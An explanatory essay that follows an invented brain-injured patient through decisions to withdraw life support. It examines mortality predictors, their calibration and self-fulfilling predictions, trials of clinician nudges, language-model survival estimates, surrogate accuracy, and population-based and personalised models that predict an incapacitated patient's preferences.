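# Robots and end-of-life decisions, and whether machines can acquire moral intuitions

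## How a decision to withdraw life support is made

Life support is treatment that replaces or sustains a vital function. A mechanical ventilator breathes for the patient, dialysis does the work of the kidneys, and certain drugs keep blood pressure up. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to limit this treatment. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* reports on 748 people who had made decisions for an intensive care patient. A third of the patients died in the unit, and 92% of those who died there had limits on their life support. Few such patients can take part in the decision, so other people have to judge what is likely to happen to them, what they would have wanted, and whether to continue treatment.

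Software already helps with a small part of this work, and some researchers want it to do much more, up to making the choice itself. Whether software should do more depends partly on which parts of the decision a machine can do well, and on whether a machine can have the moral sense that such a decision seems to need. Both questions are easier to think about with a particular patient in mind.

Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and has a severe brain injury from falling down a flight of stairs. Four days after the fall, she is unconscious in intensive care, on a ventilator. She has a husband and a grown-up daughter. She has no advance directive, which is a record people make of the treatment they would accept or refuse if they later became unable to decide. Trauma patients rarely have one, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral*.

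If Ruth's doctors take her off the ventilator, they withdraw treatment, which means stopping something that has begun. If her kidneys fail and they decide against dialysis, they withhold treatment, which means not starting it or not repeating it. Whether the two are morally equal is an old dispute, but both are common. In *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units*, which covers 2015 and 2016, doctors limited the treatment of 967 patients, withdrawing it from 57.5% and withholding it from the rest. About 22% of the 967 left intensive care alive, so limiting treatment does not always mean death within days.

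Switching off Ruth's ventilator requires five steps: forecasting her outcome, finding out what she would want, judging whether to stop ventilation, authorising the decision and carrying it out.

### Forecasting the outcome

Ruth's doctors start with brain scans, a bedside examination and their own experience. Experience is a limited guide because intensive care teams get little structured feedback from rehabilitation centres and nursing homes on how their former patients fared, a gap described in *Neurological Outcome Beyond the ICU in Patients with Severe Acute Brain Injury*.

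The doctors can also use a mortality predictor, a model that estimates from medical data how likely a patient is to die within a set time. One of the best known for head injuries, CRASH-basic, uses only four facts: the patient's age, her score on the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside measure of how responsive she is), whether her pupils react to light, and whether she has a major injury elsewhere. It calculates the probability that she will die within 14 days and the probability that she will be dead or severely disabled at six months. Another family of models, IMPACT, works similarly.

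Muehlschlegel, Rajajee and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Moderate–Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, graded the available signs and models for use in talks with families. They called CRASH and IMPACT "moderately reliable". For a model, that grade requires, among other things, an "area under the curve" above 0.7. This means that in more than 70% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model must assign the higher risk to the patient who died. Nothing they examined earned the top grade, and neither age alone nor the coma score alone earned even the moderate one. A doctor who quotes the CRASH figure to Ruth's husband should add that it is an estimate, "subject to considerable uncertainty". The studies behind these models also generally did not account for patients who died because doctors withdrew treatment.

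Prognoses become more reliable with time. Williams, Bass and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment in Disorders of Consciousness*, note that older guidelines advised waiting at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury, and that most withdrawals have happened soon after that, within a week of the injury. Newer guidelines suggest waiting at least 28 days before definitively presuming a poor prognosis. One reason is a study of head injuries in which every surviving patient who was in a vegetative state at two weeks had recovered consciousness by twelve months, and a quarter knew, or nearly knew, where they were and what day it was. These results overstate the chance of recovery because they exclude patients who died, and patients whose brains were deprived of oxygen do worse than those with head injuries. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a firm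 prognosis four days after an injury.

The decision is also harder because 15 to 25% of patients with disorders of consciousness may be covertly aware. These patients do not respond at the bedside, but brain recordings show that they are following instructions. Few hospitals can test for this.

Ruth's team therefore proposes a time-limited trial. They will agree with the family on what they hope to see after four weeks, treat her fully for that time, and then reassess with them.

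### Finding out what she would want

If Ruth could decide for herself, the doctors would ask her. Capacity is the ability to make a decision about one's own treatment. *Admission to intensive care* breaks it down into four abilities: understanding, appreciating the consequences, reasoning, and expressing a choice. A patient can be awake and still lack capacity. Doctors assess it for a specific decision at a specific time. A patient may be able to choose who visits her but not whether to have surgery, and in critical illness she may have capacity in the morning and lose it by the evening.

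Ruth plainly lacks capacity, and so do many other patients in whom it is less obvious. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, combined 23 studies from medical settings and estimated that 34% of patients lack capacity, with a confidence interval from 25 to 44%. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, put the figure at a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults at the time when key decisions are due. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* cites research in which clinicians recognised incapacity in only 42% of the patients who had it.

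The share of patients who lack capacity is far higher near the end of life. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010) covers 3,746 Americans who had died at 60 or older. Of these, 42.5% had needed a decision about their treatment, and 70.3% of that group lacked capacity. Of the patients whose treatment was limited in the German units, only 12.9% still had capacity.

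So Ruth needs a surrogate, the person who decides or speaks for a patient without capacity. In the United States, she could have named one in advance through a health care power of attorney, which is one of the two basic kinds of advance directive. The other is a living will, which gives instructions about treatment. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support* notes that a single document can do both. Ruth made neither kind of directive, so her husband becomes her surrogate.

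Funer and Hempeler set out a widely accepted order for the surrogate to follow. He first goes by any wishes the patient has expressed. If there are none, he uses substituted judgment, which means working out what she would have chosen from her values, her past choices and things she has said. He turns to best interests only if nobody knows anything about her values or if she never had capacity. He then considers what would benefit her most, as a reasonable person would see it.

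Expressed wishes come first for two reasons. The first is that they are better evidence of what the patient wants. For the second, Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that an advance directive is an act as well as a piece of evidence. The person who writes one has made a choice, which other people can respect or override. A guess about what she would have preferred, even a correct one, does not have the same standing. This matters for software because a model can supply at most a very good guess.

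Ruth's husband has only one remark of hers to guide him. Years ago, after visiting an uncle in a nursing home, she said she would never want to live like that. He does not know whether she meant the wheelchair, the confusion or the nursing home. Surrogates often misjudge what a patient would want, and they find the job distressing.

### Judging whether to stop

Suppose the four weeks are over. Ruth opens her eyes but does not follow instructions. The doctors think she will probably survive with severe disability, and that there is a small chance she will one day talk with her family again. Her husband believes she would accept using a wheelchair but not a life in which she recognised nobody.

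Even when the forecast and the patient's wishes are known, somebody still has to judge whether a small chance of a life she would value justifies months of treatment she might have hated, and at what point that chance is too small to justify it.

Decisions to withdraw life support are also associated with factors other than the patient's prognosis and wishes. In *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 studies of patients with severe brain injuries. Each extra year of age was typically associated with a 2 to 6% higher risk of withdrawal, and in one study age predicted early withdrawal better than the severity of the injury did. Most of the studies that looked at race, nearly all of them American, found withdrawal more common among white patients. In a study of 37,931 patients, those on Medicare, the American public insurance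 mainly for older people, were 55% more likely than privately insured patients to have treatment withdrawn, and those paying for themselves were 36% more likely.

Not all of this is bias, because older patients recover less well, and more of them may have told their families that they had had enough. Differences between hospitals are harder to excuse, and Ruth's chances may depend on which hospital she was taken to. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, withdrawal preceded between 45 and 87% of deaths from severe head injury in one study, depending on the centre. Muehlschlegel and colleagues report a range of 0 to 96% for withdrawal in European centres, and say that the variation persists after adjusting for important differences between patients.

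Probably the best argument for using software in these decisions is that it would at least treat similar cases the same way. But a model trained on past decisions would also learn the habits of the people who made them, which is a reason for caution.

People making these judgments rely on moral intuition as well as argument. A moral intuition is a judgment, made without conscious reasoning, that something is right or wrong. For example, a nurse may feel at once, whether or not she could defend the feeling, that it would be wrong to switch off the ventilator before Ruth's daughter has arrived.

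### Authorising the decision

Judging that life support should be withdrawn is different from authorising its withdrawal. Authorising means giving the permission that makes the act legitimate, and being accountable for it afterwards. Ruth's daughter may be quite sure that treatment should stop, and a junior doctor may agree with her, but neither can order it.

Who makes the decision varies from place to place. Abboud and colleagues describe the surrogate making it together with the clinical team, while *Agreement between Family Members and the Physician's View in the ICU Environment* describes intensive care physicians making it. A study in 36 countries found that doctors discussed the decision with families in 95.0% of cases in northern Europe, 74.9% in central Europe and 46.4% in southern Europe. Depending on the country, Ruth's husband might make the decision or only be told about it.

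Families can also withhold permission when everyone expected them to give it. Williams and colleagues describe a "regret paradox" in which a family agrees in advance on what recovery would have to look like, the patient falls short of it, and the family frequently chooses to continue anyway. The family may have lost their nerve, or they may have learned something about what the patient's life is now like. Designing a system to hold them to the original agreement would mean assuming that they had lost their nerve.

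### Carrying it out

If Ruth's husband and doctors agree to stop, the aim of her care changes from cure to comfort. Staff give drugs for pain and breathlessness, remove the monitors and lines she no longer needs, and then stop the ventilator, usually with the family in the room if they want to be there. Most of the work is caring for Ruth and her husband. Someone has to watch her for signs of distress and adjust the drugs, and someone has to tell her husband what the change in her breathing means and stay with him.

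This process is harder outside a hospital. Patients who leave intensive care without regaining consciousness often go to nursing facilities. Williams and colleagues found that the rules for American nursing facilities require a doctor or similar clinician to visit patients only once every 30 days.

### Euthanasia and assisted suicide

In active euthanasia, a doctor gives a patient a drug to end her life. In assisted suicide, the patient takes the final step herself, with means that someone else has supplied. Withdrawing life support differs from both because the doctors stop a treatment and give Ruth nothing to cause her death. If she dies, she dies of her injury, even if the doctors fully expected it.

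Intensive care researchers separately count decisions to withhold treatment, to withdraw it, and to actively hasten death. *End-of-life practices in the Intensive Care Unit* reports on 4,248 patients in 17 countries who died or had their treatment limited. Doctors withheld treatment from 38% and withdrew it from 33%. Another 2% were in the category "active shortening of the dying process", though in one country the figure was 19%.

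Some authors call withdrawal "passive euthanasia" because the doctor knowingly allows a death she could have delayed. Others reject the term because, in their view, euthanasia implies an intention to kill, whereas a doctor who withdraws life support intends to respect a refusal or to stop treatment that no longer helps.

### What a machine could take over

Delegation here means giving a system part of the decision, in one of three roles. An adviser supplies information or a recommendation that people are free to ignore. A decision-maker makes the decision itself. An executor carries out a decision someone else has made, as a timer would if it stopped a ventilator at an hour the doctors had chosen.

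A system can have different roles in different tasks, and may have none in most of them. The CRASH calculator advises on Ruth's forecast and has no part in the other four tasks. A timer could carry out the decision without containing any information about her. The question "should a machine decide?" is therefore too coarse, and arguments about it often go wrong because one side is thinking of a calculator and the other of a robot that switches off life support.

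A model meant to advise can also end up making the decision. A preference predictor is a model that estimates which treatment a patient would choose, using data on similar people or her own writings and records. Annette Rid and David Wendler, who made the first formal proposal for one in 2014, imagined three ways of using it: as an aid to discussion, as a "weak default" that stands unless the surrogate objects, or as a "strong default" that stands unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values. The first is plainly advice. Under the third, Ruth's exhausted husband would have to make a case against the prediction, and the model would usually, in effect, decide.

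Funer and Hempeler also describe a proposal that goes further, to give an "autonomy algorithm" the authority to decide for patients without a legally authorised surrogate.

As of 2026, most of this is not yet in clinical use. The calculators for head injury are free to use online, and the 2024 guideline supports them as advice, although according to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, many clinicians are abandoning prognostic scales of this general kind. Preference predictors are much further from clinical use. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) knew of no functional prototype for clinical practice, and a year later Funer and Hempeler could cite only first studies of technical feasibility.

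Newer systems for intensive care mostly address other decisions, and they too are advisory. A model from Leiden estimates the risk that a patient who leaves intensive care will have to return. ICT&health's *Uitlegbare AI helpt IC-artsen risico op heropname inschatten* reports that the model is not yet in clinical use and that the final judgment stays with the clinician. VentPilot, which a Korean and American team published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. In past records, patients whose care happened to resemble its recommendations spent 5.0 more days off the ventilator in one group and 3.1 more in another. But Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that no patient had been treated on its advice, so the difference may reflect which patients were easier to treat.

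A news search in October 2026, which was not exhaustive, found no system that withdraws life support on its own authority.

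## Models that predict death, and what doctors do with the prediction

The CRASH calculator uses four facts about Ruth to estimate the probability that she will die within 14 days. Before her husband relies heavily on that estimate, he should ask where it comes from and what happened to the patients whose data it is based on.

### How a mortality predictor works

Developers build a mortality predictor from the records of past patients. Each record contains what doctors knew at some early point, such as the patient's age, blood pressure or stage of cancer, and what happened to her afterwards. The developers then choose an outcome for the model to predict, and this choice limits what anyone can learn from the score. A forecast of death within 14 days, for example, does not predict whether Ruth would recognise her husband if she lived.

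Next, a computer searches for the combination of facts that best separates the patients who died from those who lived. In the simplest models, each fact raises or lowers the risk by a fixed amount. A random survival forest is more flexible. It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups, for instance by age and then by whether a cancer has spread. For a new patient, the forest averages how long people lived in the matching group from each tree. The developers then test the model on patients whose records they left out of training, because a model can fit its training data closely and still predict poorly for new patients.

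The result is a risk score, usually a probability. Somebody has to set a threshold above which staff will act. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients will die within six months. A low threshold might flag 200 patients, including 80 of those who will die, which means 120 false alarms and 20 missed deaths. A high threshold might flag only 50, including 40 who will die, which means 10 false alarms and 60 missed deaths.

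The better threshold depends on what doctors do with a flag. If they offer the patient a conversation, 120 false alarms take some time and cause some worry, but if they withdraw life support, ten false alarms could mean ten needless deaths.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination, in statistics, is a model's ability to rank patients correctly. For example, a model might give risks of 80% and 40% to two patients who died, and 50%, 20% and 10% to three who lived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who lived. The patient who died has the higher risk score in every pair except 40% against 50%, so the model scores 5/6, or about 0.83. This score is the "area under the curve" from the head injury guideline. A similar measure, the c-index, also takes account of who died sooner. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

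Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed deaths. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of dying, good calibration means that about 30 of them die. If only 15 die, the model has predicted twice the observed death rate, however well it ranks patients by risk.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the developers halved all five scores in the first example, the ranking would stay the same and the model would still score 0.83, but its probabilities would be half what they were. A model that gave every patient in a unit the unit's average death rate could be well calibrated overall, but it couldn't distinguish patients at higher risk from those at lower risk.

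A ranking of patients is enough for a palliative care team deciding whom to visit first, but Ruth's husband needs a calibrated probability. If a doctor tells him the risk is 95%, he will reasonably take this to mean that about 95 of 100 patients like her died.

A model can also lose its calibration when it is used at a new hospital with different patients or different treatment. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, point out that most of the data used to train medical AI is in English and comes from American clinics. They suggest that hospitals elsewhere may need to train these tools on local data and test them locally before relying on them.

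### Language models and photographs

Patients can now ask a chatbot how long they have to live. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, tested how good the answers are. They took records of people with five kinds of cancer from the public MSK-CHORD collection and the Providence hospital network, and turned them into short written case descriptions. They gave these to general-purpose language models with no special training for the task, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the models' estimates with those of random survival forests trained on the same kind of patient.

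The language model estimated survival time nearly as well as the forests did, and better for one group. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its average error was 5.5 years, against 6.6 for the forest. For the most common type of lung cancer in the same collection, it was 2.35 years against 2.16, and for colorectal cancer at Providence it was 7.7 against 6.5. These errors are large for both methods. Errors were smaller over short periods, but an estimate that is typically off by two years or more doesn't much help a family make decisions about the next month.

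The language model was worse at ranking patients for every cancer in both collections. Even for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, where its estimates of time were better, its c-index was 0.75 against the forest's 0.82. The paper is inconsistent about calibration, but the language model failed the test in most cases on either account. In the results section it fails for every cancer in both collections, while in the discussion it is described as well calibrated for two cancers at Providence.

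For nearly all the cancers, the further ahead the language model predicted, the more it underestimated how long people would live. A family that asks a chatbot whether to continue treatment may therefore get an answer that favours stopping it. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn that clinicians or insurers could misuse such predictions to deny care.

A group at Mass General Brigham in Boston built a model that predicts cancer patients' survival from a photograph of the face combined with other clinical information. According to TVN24's *AI przewidziała poziom ryzyka śmierci. Jak tego dokonała?*, a Polish news report on the group's study in The Lancet Digital Health, the researchers first trained the model on more than 40 million photographs of faces, then adapted it to predict survival. Of the 122 patients the model classed as high-risk, 52.5% died within 90 days, compared with about 2% of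 the 975 in the lowest-risk group.

This large difference shows that the model separates the extremes. But about 58 of the 122 high-risk patients were still alive after 90 days, so a doctor who treated "high-risk" as "dying" would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

The group also built a model that estimates a person's age from the face alone. Among 1,060 cancer patients who looked more than 20 years older than they were, 21% died within 90 days, compared with about 6% of those who looked at least ten years younger. Doctors have long judged patients partly by their faces, and Hippocrates listed sunken eyes and a sharp nose among the signs of approaching death. Mirosław Bober, a professor of machine intelligence at the University of Surrey quoted by TVN24, says the study did not test whether the software detects anything an experienced doctor would miss.

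Both studies concern cancer patients, who can usually still speak for themselves. Prince and colleagues cite a Taiwanese model that is closer to Ruth's situation. It predicted deaths among critically ill patients on ventilators at 30 days, 90 days and one year. They describe it as accurate, but the researchers checked its predictions against past records, in which the deaths can include those that followed a decision to stop treatment.

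### The Pennsylvania trials

An accurate forecast is useful only if it improves what doctors do. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether forecasts did this for cancer doctors, who often put off talking to patients about how they want to be treated as they near death.

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested a mortality predictor combined with a "nudge", an electronic prompt to talk to the patients whom the model had flagged. They ran a stepped-wedge cluster randomised trial, in which groups of clinicians adopt a new system one after another, in random order, until all of them have it. Comparing groups that have the system with groups still waiting for it helps separate its effect from changes that were happening anyway. According to The ASCO Post's *Behavioral Nudges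 Combined With Machine Learning Mortality Estimates*, the trial covered nearly 15,000 patients, and the nudges tripled the rate of conversations about patients' goals at the end of life.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed up the effects on treatment. By then the conversation rate had quadrupled, according to Penn Medicine, the investigators' own institution. The use of aggressive chemotherapy and other systemic therapy (drugs that act throughout the body) also fell significantly among patients near death. Such treatment at the end of life is associated with poor quality of life and with side effects that can put people in hospital for their last days.

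These results are encouraging, but "quadrupled" could describe a rise from 2% to 8% or from 20% to 80%. The trials also tested the prediction and the prompt together, so a prompt based on something much cruder, such as the stage of the cancer, might have achieved part of the effect. Less chemotherapy is an improvement only if the patients wanted less. That is plausible when they have just had a conversation about it, but it doesn't follow from the numbers.

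Further nudging seems to add less. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports a later trial with 4,450 patients at high risk of dying within 180 days. Nudging clinicians and patients together produced a "marginal improvement" in the recording of such conversations, a ratio of 1.55 where 1 would mean no advantage. The comparison group was an "active control", which normally means that it also received some intervention, so there may have been less room for improvement. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication*, a protocol for a trial of the same design, describes nudges that also compare clinicians' performance with that of their colleagues.

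In all these trials, doctors responded to a forecast of death by asking the patient questions. The patient could correct a false alarm by saying that she wanted every available treatment. Ruth cannot do that, and nobody could have identified her as at risk before she fell down the stairs. The trials are good evidence for using mortality predictors to start conversations early, but weak evidence for using them to decide whether to stop treatment once the patient is unconscious.

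### Self-fulfilling predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that helps cause the outcome it forecasts, and so appears correct. Suppose a model gives each of 100 intensive care patients a 98% risk of death, when 20 of them would live if treatment continued. Their doctors trust the model and withdraw life support from all 100, and all of them die. When the hospital audits the model, it finds 98 predicted deaths and 100 actual deaths, so the model's calibration looks excellent.

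The real risk of death with treatment was 80%, so 20 of the 100 people who died could have lived. No one could tell this from the records, because they would look the same if the model had been right and none of the 100 could have survived.

The 20 deaths also make the model's discrimination look better, because these patients had very high risk scores. Had they survived, those scores would have counted against the model's ranking.

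This can happen even if doctors withdraw support from only some of these patients. If they withdraw it from a share *w* of them, chosen without regard to who could have lived, the observed death rate is 80% + 20% × *w*. That is 80% if they never withdraw support, 90% if they withdraw it from half, and 100% if they withdraw it from all. The death rate in a hospital's records therefore depends on how often its doctors withdraw support as well as on the disease. The effect could be large for head injuries, where many deaths follow withdrawal.

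The problem gets worse if developers train the next version of the model on these outcomes. The 100 deaths become 100 new examples of such patients dying, and the next patient's score goes up. Prince and colleagues note that doctors' own judgments of futility already have this problem, but they worry that machine learning could make it worse, and that the influence on outcomes will grow as more hospitals use such systems. The problem can arise even if the doctors never saw a score. If they have usually given up on a certain kind of patient, a model trained on their records will predict that such patients will die.

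Researchers can look for the error by running the model silently. The computer scores each patient, nobody at the bedside sees the score, and researchers later compare the scores with what happened. This prevents the score from influencing treatment, but the doctors' own pessimism still can. If they withdraw support, for their own reasons, from the patients the model predicted would die, those deaths will still appear to confirm the model.

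A randomised trial in which only some units saw the scores would be more informative. If similar patients died more often in those units, the scores would be the likely cause. The Pennsylvania trials show that hospitals can introduce a mortality predictor in random order, but those trials were designed to increase conversations, not to detect self-fulfilling predictions about life support.

Researchers could also test a model at hospitals where doctors rarely withdraw treatment after severe head injury. If it predicts 98% mortality and a fifth of such patients survive, it overestimates mortality there. But these hospitals may differ in other ways, such as how good their rehabilitation is.

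The most direct method is to keep treating patients longer and see who recovers, as Ruth's doctors are doing for four weeks. The head injury study behind the newer advice to wait 28 days is only a partial example. It left out patients who died, so it cannot be used to calculate the missing survival rate.

There are also statistical remedies. Prince and colleagues suggest that developers give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and look for patients whose doctors had no AI prediction or continued treatment despite a poor one. This is sensible but difficult, because doctors do not choose at random whom to keep treating. Suppose they withdraw support from the 60 sickest of our 100 patients, and all 60 die, though five would have lived with treatment. Of the other 40, 15 survive. The true survival rate with treatment is therefore 20%. Counting everyone gives 15%, which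 is too low, and leaving out the 60 gives 37.5%, which is too high by a larger margin.

Prince and colleagues offer their remedy as a proposal, and say they mostly anticipate problems in their review because there is little evidence to analyse. The gap matters in practice for Ruth, because the CRASH figure her husband hears probably lacks even a rough correction for withdrawal of treatment.

### Why a probability does not settle futility

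Doctors call a treatment futile when it has no realistic prospect of achieving its purpose. Even an accurate prediction of death may not show that a treatment is futile.

Even if developers solved every problem above, and a perfectly calibrated model put Ruth's chance of dying despite treatment at 97%, her doctor and her husband could still disagree about whether to treat her. Her doctor might think a 3% chance of survival is too small to justify months on a ventilator, while her husband might reply that without the ventilator she has no chance at all. They agree on the probability, so a better estimate would not settle their disagreement. Prince and colleagues describe any cut-off, whether 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, as arbitrary, and note that when the alternative is certain death, patients may reasonably want a treatment that will very probably fail.

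Survival may also be the wrong thing to measure. Prince and colleagues give the example of surgery for a blocked bowel in a permanently unconscious patient. The operation may well succeed, but some would still call it futile because the patient will never be aware of anything. For Ruth, who said she would never want to live like her uncle, a high chance of survival could even be a reason to stop treatment. The decision then depends on which kinds of survival she would accept, and a mortality predictor has no data on that.

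Sometimes the real issue is cost. A 3% chance might justify a bed in a half-empty unit but not in a full one, even though the patient's condition is the same. Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes tell patients a treatment is futile when the main reason for stopping is that it uses too many resources. A risk score could make this worse by making a decision about money look like a medical finding. A family that knew the real reason could at least dispute it or ask another hospital to take the patient.

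The law sets no common threshold either. Texas permits doctors to withdraw treatment they consider futile after consulting an ethics committee. In Canada, according to Prince and colleagues, doctors cannot withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own. They must try to resolve the conflict, and the surrogate or an independent board has the final say. Based on Ruth's 97%, doctors could therefore withdraw her treatment over her husband's objection in Texas but not in Canada.

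Defenders of mortality predictors reply that human prognosis has the same faults. Prince and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians' forecasts are often inaccurate, particularly in palliative care. Doctors also have biases, cannot always explain their judgments, and made self-fulfilling predictions long before they had computers. On this view, a model should be compared with the doctors Ruth would otherwise have, and if it forecasts better than they do, ignoring it leaves her worse off. Prince and colleagues still consider accuracy necessary but not sufficient, and want doctors or courts to keep the final responsibility.

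This is a largely convincing case for using models as advisers, but it is weaker on fairness than it first appears. Prince and colleagues cite a result by Kleinberg and colleagues that if groups have different death rates, a model generally cannot be calibrated within every group and also make its mistakes equally often in each. For example, a model might give 100 older and 100 younger patients a risk of death of either 80% or 20%, with half of the older patients and a fifth of the younger ones getting the high score. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the patients with the high score die in each group, as do 20% of those with the low score. Then 50 older patients live, 10 of whom had the high score, and 68 younger patients live, only 4 of whom had it. Older patients who live are thus more than three times as likely to have been given the high score (20% against 6%). Doctors face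 the same trade-off, so this is no reason to prefer their judgment, but someone has to choose which kind of fairness to give up.

The reply also depends on showing that the model forecasts better than doctors do, which is hard when predictions are self-fulfilling. In the earlier example, all 100 patients died after doctors withdrew their life support. A doctor who had put their risk of death at 80% would have been exactly right about their risk if treatment had continued, but in the audit her forecast would be off by 20 deaths and the model's by two.

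## Models that predict what an unconscious patient would want

Ruth's husband has only one remark about a nursing home to help him work out what she would choose. Researchers have tested how well surrogates like him judge a patient's wishes by describing an imagined illness to patients who still have capacity, asking what treatment they would want, and comparing the answers with what their surrogates say. In *Substituted judgment*, for example, chronically ill elderly patients said whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and if they had progressive dementia. The researchers compared these answers with the views of close relatives and primary care doctors.

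### How often surrogates are right

David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed the published studies of surrogates' accuracy in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Ahmad's *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites their review for an accuracy of 68%, and Funer and Hempeler likewise report that surrogates misjudge around a third of cases. Meeker and Jezewski reviewed 51 studies of families making end-of-life decisions and called surrogates' accuracy "low to moderate".

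Prince and colleagues make the stronger claim that surrogates fail in a third to a half of cases. Being wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than tossing a coin. The higher figure may come from asking about research rather than treatment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites one study in which surrogates were right only a little over half the time about whether patients would take part in research. For treatment at the end of life, the paper also gives an error rate of a third or more. Ruth's husband, for example, probably knows more about her view of nursing homes than about her view of clinical trials.

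The review's overall figure of 68% can't tell us how much surrogates know about the people they speak for, even though they seem to do better than a coin toss. Suppose 80% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, and a surrogate knows this but knows nothing about the patient. If he guesses "refuse" at random 80% of the time, he and the patient will both say "refuse" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "accept" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so he will also be right 68% of the time. That score would show real knowledge of the patient if the question divided patients evenly, because guessing would then be right only half the time.

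Ruth's case is also one of the harder ones. In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, Wendler says that surrogates make mistakes when a scenario radically changes the patient's cognitive state, and that people are often unsure what they themselves would want in that condition.

One source of error is the surrogate's own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) summarises an experiment that Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published in JAMA Network Open in October 2026. Nearly 6,000 people each read two short cases about an unconscious 85-year-old who had already depended on others before a sudden, severe illness. Only one of the two patients had dementia. The researchers randomly varied other details, such as whether there was an advance directive and whether the decision concerned a ventilator or a feeding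 tube.

Participants thought the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment in 39.8% of cases without dementia and 21.5% of cases with it. Even when the patient had left a directive asking for such treatment, participants were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if she had dementia. Participants who would want the treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient.

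The cases did not give the patient's chance of survival or the severity of the dementia, so some participants may have been guessing at a worse prognosis. Such guesses would explain less of the finding about their own preferences, since what someone wants for himself is little evidence about an invented stranger. *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues), found the same tendency when the patient's wishes were unclear. Both studies advise people to choose a surrogate who shares their values, but Ruth never chose a surrogate.

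### Predicting from similar people

Rid and Wendler proposed a preference predictor in 2014 to reduce the guesswork in surrogates' decisions. Researchers would survey many people about their age, sex, education, religion, health, values and experience of illness, and about which treatments they would want in various imagined situations. They would then use the answers to build a statistical model of which traits go with which choices. When a patient loses capacity, staff would enter her traits and the decision she faces, and the model would estimate how likely she is to want the treatment.

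Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer who develops a chest infection. To predict whether she would want to go to intensive care, the model would look at what thousands of similar people said they would want. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler thought that evidence already showed such a model could do at least as well as surrogates for an "average person".

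A model can predict patients' choices more accurately than surrogates do without distinguishing between patients. Suppose 1,000 patients face a decision about long-term ventilation, and 800 of them would refuse it. A model based only on that proportion would predict refusal every time. It would be right 80% of the time, which is far better than surrogates do, but wrong about all 200 patients who want to be ventilated.

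Suppose surrogates are right 68% of the time, both for patients who would refuse and for patients who would accept. They make 320 mistakes, compared with the model's 200. But they correctly identify 136 of the 200 patients who want ventilation and miss only 64. In the other 256 cases, patients get treatment they would have refused.

Whether the model or the surrogates do better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the model does better. If taking a patient off a ventilator she wanted is twice as bad as keeping her on one she didn't want, the model scores 400 and the surrogates score 384 (128 + 256), where lower is better, so the surrogates do slightly better. Ahmad argues that the mistakes are unequal because a wrong do-not-resuscitate order can irreversibly deny a patient life-saving treatment, while doctors and relatives can still review the opposite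 mistake. Ahmad proposes training the model with a heavier penalty for wrongly withholding treatment.

More information about the patients would improve the predictions. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 belong to a religious community, and 150 of these want ventilation, as do 50 of the other 750. A model that predicts acceptance for the believers and refusal for everyone else is right about 850 patients, and it wrongly predicts refusal for only 50 of the 200 who want ventilation. But it still bases each prediction on the patient's group, so it is wrong about the 100 believers who would refuse.

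The model could avoid some of this harm by reporting a probability. The statement "80% of people like Ruth would refuse" is true of the group, and her husband can still say that she was never like other people.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

Critics of the population model objected that a decision about one patient should reflect her own values, whatever people like her tend to want. A second design, the "personalised patient preference predictor", or P4, is meant to meet this objection. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, defend it in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Some of them first proposed it in 2024.

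Developers would start with a large language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They would collect text written by or about the patient, such as emails, messages, blog posts and medical records. If she had agreed in advance, they might add interviews or her answers to questions about imagined illnesses. They would then fine-tune the model, training it further on this collection so that its output becomes more like what she would write. They could give some sources more weight than others. When she lost capacity, her surrogate or doctors could describe her situation to the model and ask what she would want.

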